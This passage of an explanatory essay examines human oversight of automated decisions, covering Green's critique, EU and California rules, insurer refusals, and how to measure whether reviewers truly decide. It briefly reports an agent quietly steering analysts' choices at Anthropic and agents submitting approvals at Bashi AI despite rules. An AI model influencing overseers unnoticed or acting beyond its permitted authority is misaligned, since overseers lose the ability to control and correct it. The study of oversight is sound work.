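In 2022, the technology policy researcher Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He wrote that people generally cannot do what these rules expect, because they often follow software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Yet he argued that the rules still make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt the system, point to the person supervising it, and blame that person when something goes wrong instead of fixing the system.

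Green would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, the proposal would require an organisation to justify using the system and evaluate it, then submit it for democratic review and approval. The insurer would have to prove that its refusals were sound before sending any, instead of promising that an employee would catch the bad ones.

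The evidence on overrides and deference supports Green's first point in many settings. The best reply is that a law can require both kinds of oversight, and that each can catch mistakes the other would miss. An evaluation before launch can show that the software misjudges back operations in general, but not that a particular patient has already tried physiotherapy. California's law requires a clinician for each refusal and requires insurers to review their software periodically and open it to inspection.

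Requiring a clinician to sign each refusal can also help patients, even if the clinician never overturns one. If approvals are automatic but each refusal takes ten minutes of a clinician's time, the insurer has a reason to approve doubtful requests that cost little. It also can't refuse thousands of patients overnight without hiring more clinicians. Both effects disappear if the clinician can sign a refusal in a few seconds.

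Green's criticism is harder to answer when the law requires only that someone be able to intervene, as Article 14 mostly does. Warning reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's analysts followed their agent's preferences without noticing, and they could not have learned from a general warning which of their choices the agent had influenced.

### Testing whether a person really decided

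The easiest way for regulators and companies to check a reviewer's work is to measure the time spent on each case. A clinician who signs 480 files in an eight-hour day has an average of one minute for each, which is too little to read a patient's records. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the records, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

A reviewer also needs the power to overrule the AI. *EU AI Act human oversight* gives the example of a reviewer who can do so only by escalating the case to someone else. The insurer could compare how much work it takes to agree with the AI and to disagree. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a form and a manager's permission, reviewers will probably disagree less often than they should. The same is true if they have to meet a target for refusals or lose a bonus for working slowly.

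Access to the evidence behind the agent's summary is just as important. The insurer could record how often reviewers open the original files and ask them to write down a fact from the file that supports each refusal. In the SCHUFA case, a bank employee would have had trouble questioning a score because SCHUFA did not normally tell lenders how it calculated scores.

Override rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 1,000 requests and gives each a 20% chance of being valid. If its probabilities are calibrated, about 200 of the requests are valid, so reviewers who overturn only ten refusals miss nearly all of them. If the AI gives each request a 2% chance, only about 20 are valid, and overturning ten refusals could catch half of them.

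A high override rate can be bad too. In the 2% group, the reviewer from the earlier table would overturn 214 refusals, but only 18 of those requests would be valid. A law that set a minimum override rate would encourage careless overrides. It would be better to compare the rate with the number of mistakes the AI is expected to make, and then check a sample of the overrides.

The same problem affects the reasoning in SCHUFA. Banks may have followed low scores almost always because they deferred without thinking, or because the scores were usually right. The Court did not need to know which, because a person deserves an explanation either way. But a company has to know which explanation applies to its own reviewers if it wants to tell whether they add anything. Planting errors or getting a second opinion on a random sample would help it find out.

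### Where companies draw the line

Most decisions that AI could make in an office fall outside these laws, so companies have to set their own limits. In a September 2026 survey of American executives by the consulting firm KPMG, 49% said their organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide by itself. In the same survey, 62% said they were building, testing or deploying AI agents, so at least 13% were working with agents but had not defined such situations.

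Technology companies seem to have moved fastest. In KPMG's survey, the share of technology leaders who had identified such uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter (Blake, 2026, *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*). KPMG's previous technology survey had only 100 respondents, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large rise. Different people may have answered, though, or the same people may have understood the question differently after a summer of widely reported incidents with AI agents.

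Health insurers appear to reserve roughly the same decisions for people as the state laws do. The Kansas researchers summarise a 2025 survey of 93 insurance companies by American insurance regulators. Of the companies selling individual health insurance, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve requests in advance, and 12% to deny them. The survey doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the law, from worries about lawsuits or from concern for patients.

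Many companies have a person check the result rather than each step. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025), 61% of respondents said they would require human oversight of agents, and 42% described having a person validate the output without overseeing every action.

These surveys rely on executives' accounts of their own companies, and KPMG sells advice on managing AI. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a person decides, as when agents submitted approvals at Bashi AI. In *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), the founder of a financial technology company cites a Deloitte report, according to which only one in five companies has a mature system for governing agents.

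For its June 2026 *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey*, KPMG also asked technology leaders what leads their companies to override an AI's output. 51% named a conflict with legal requirements, 45% a low confidence or quality score, and 40% a risk above a set limit. Only 29% named a difference between the AI's recommendation and the company's own business judgement. Software can detect a low score or a breached limit by itself, so many of these overrides may not depend on a person noticing that the AI is wrong.
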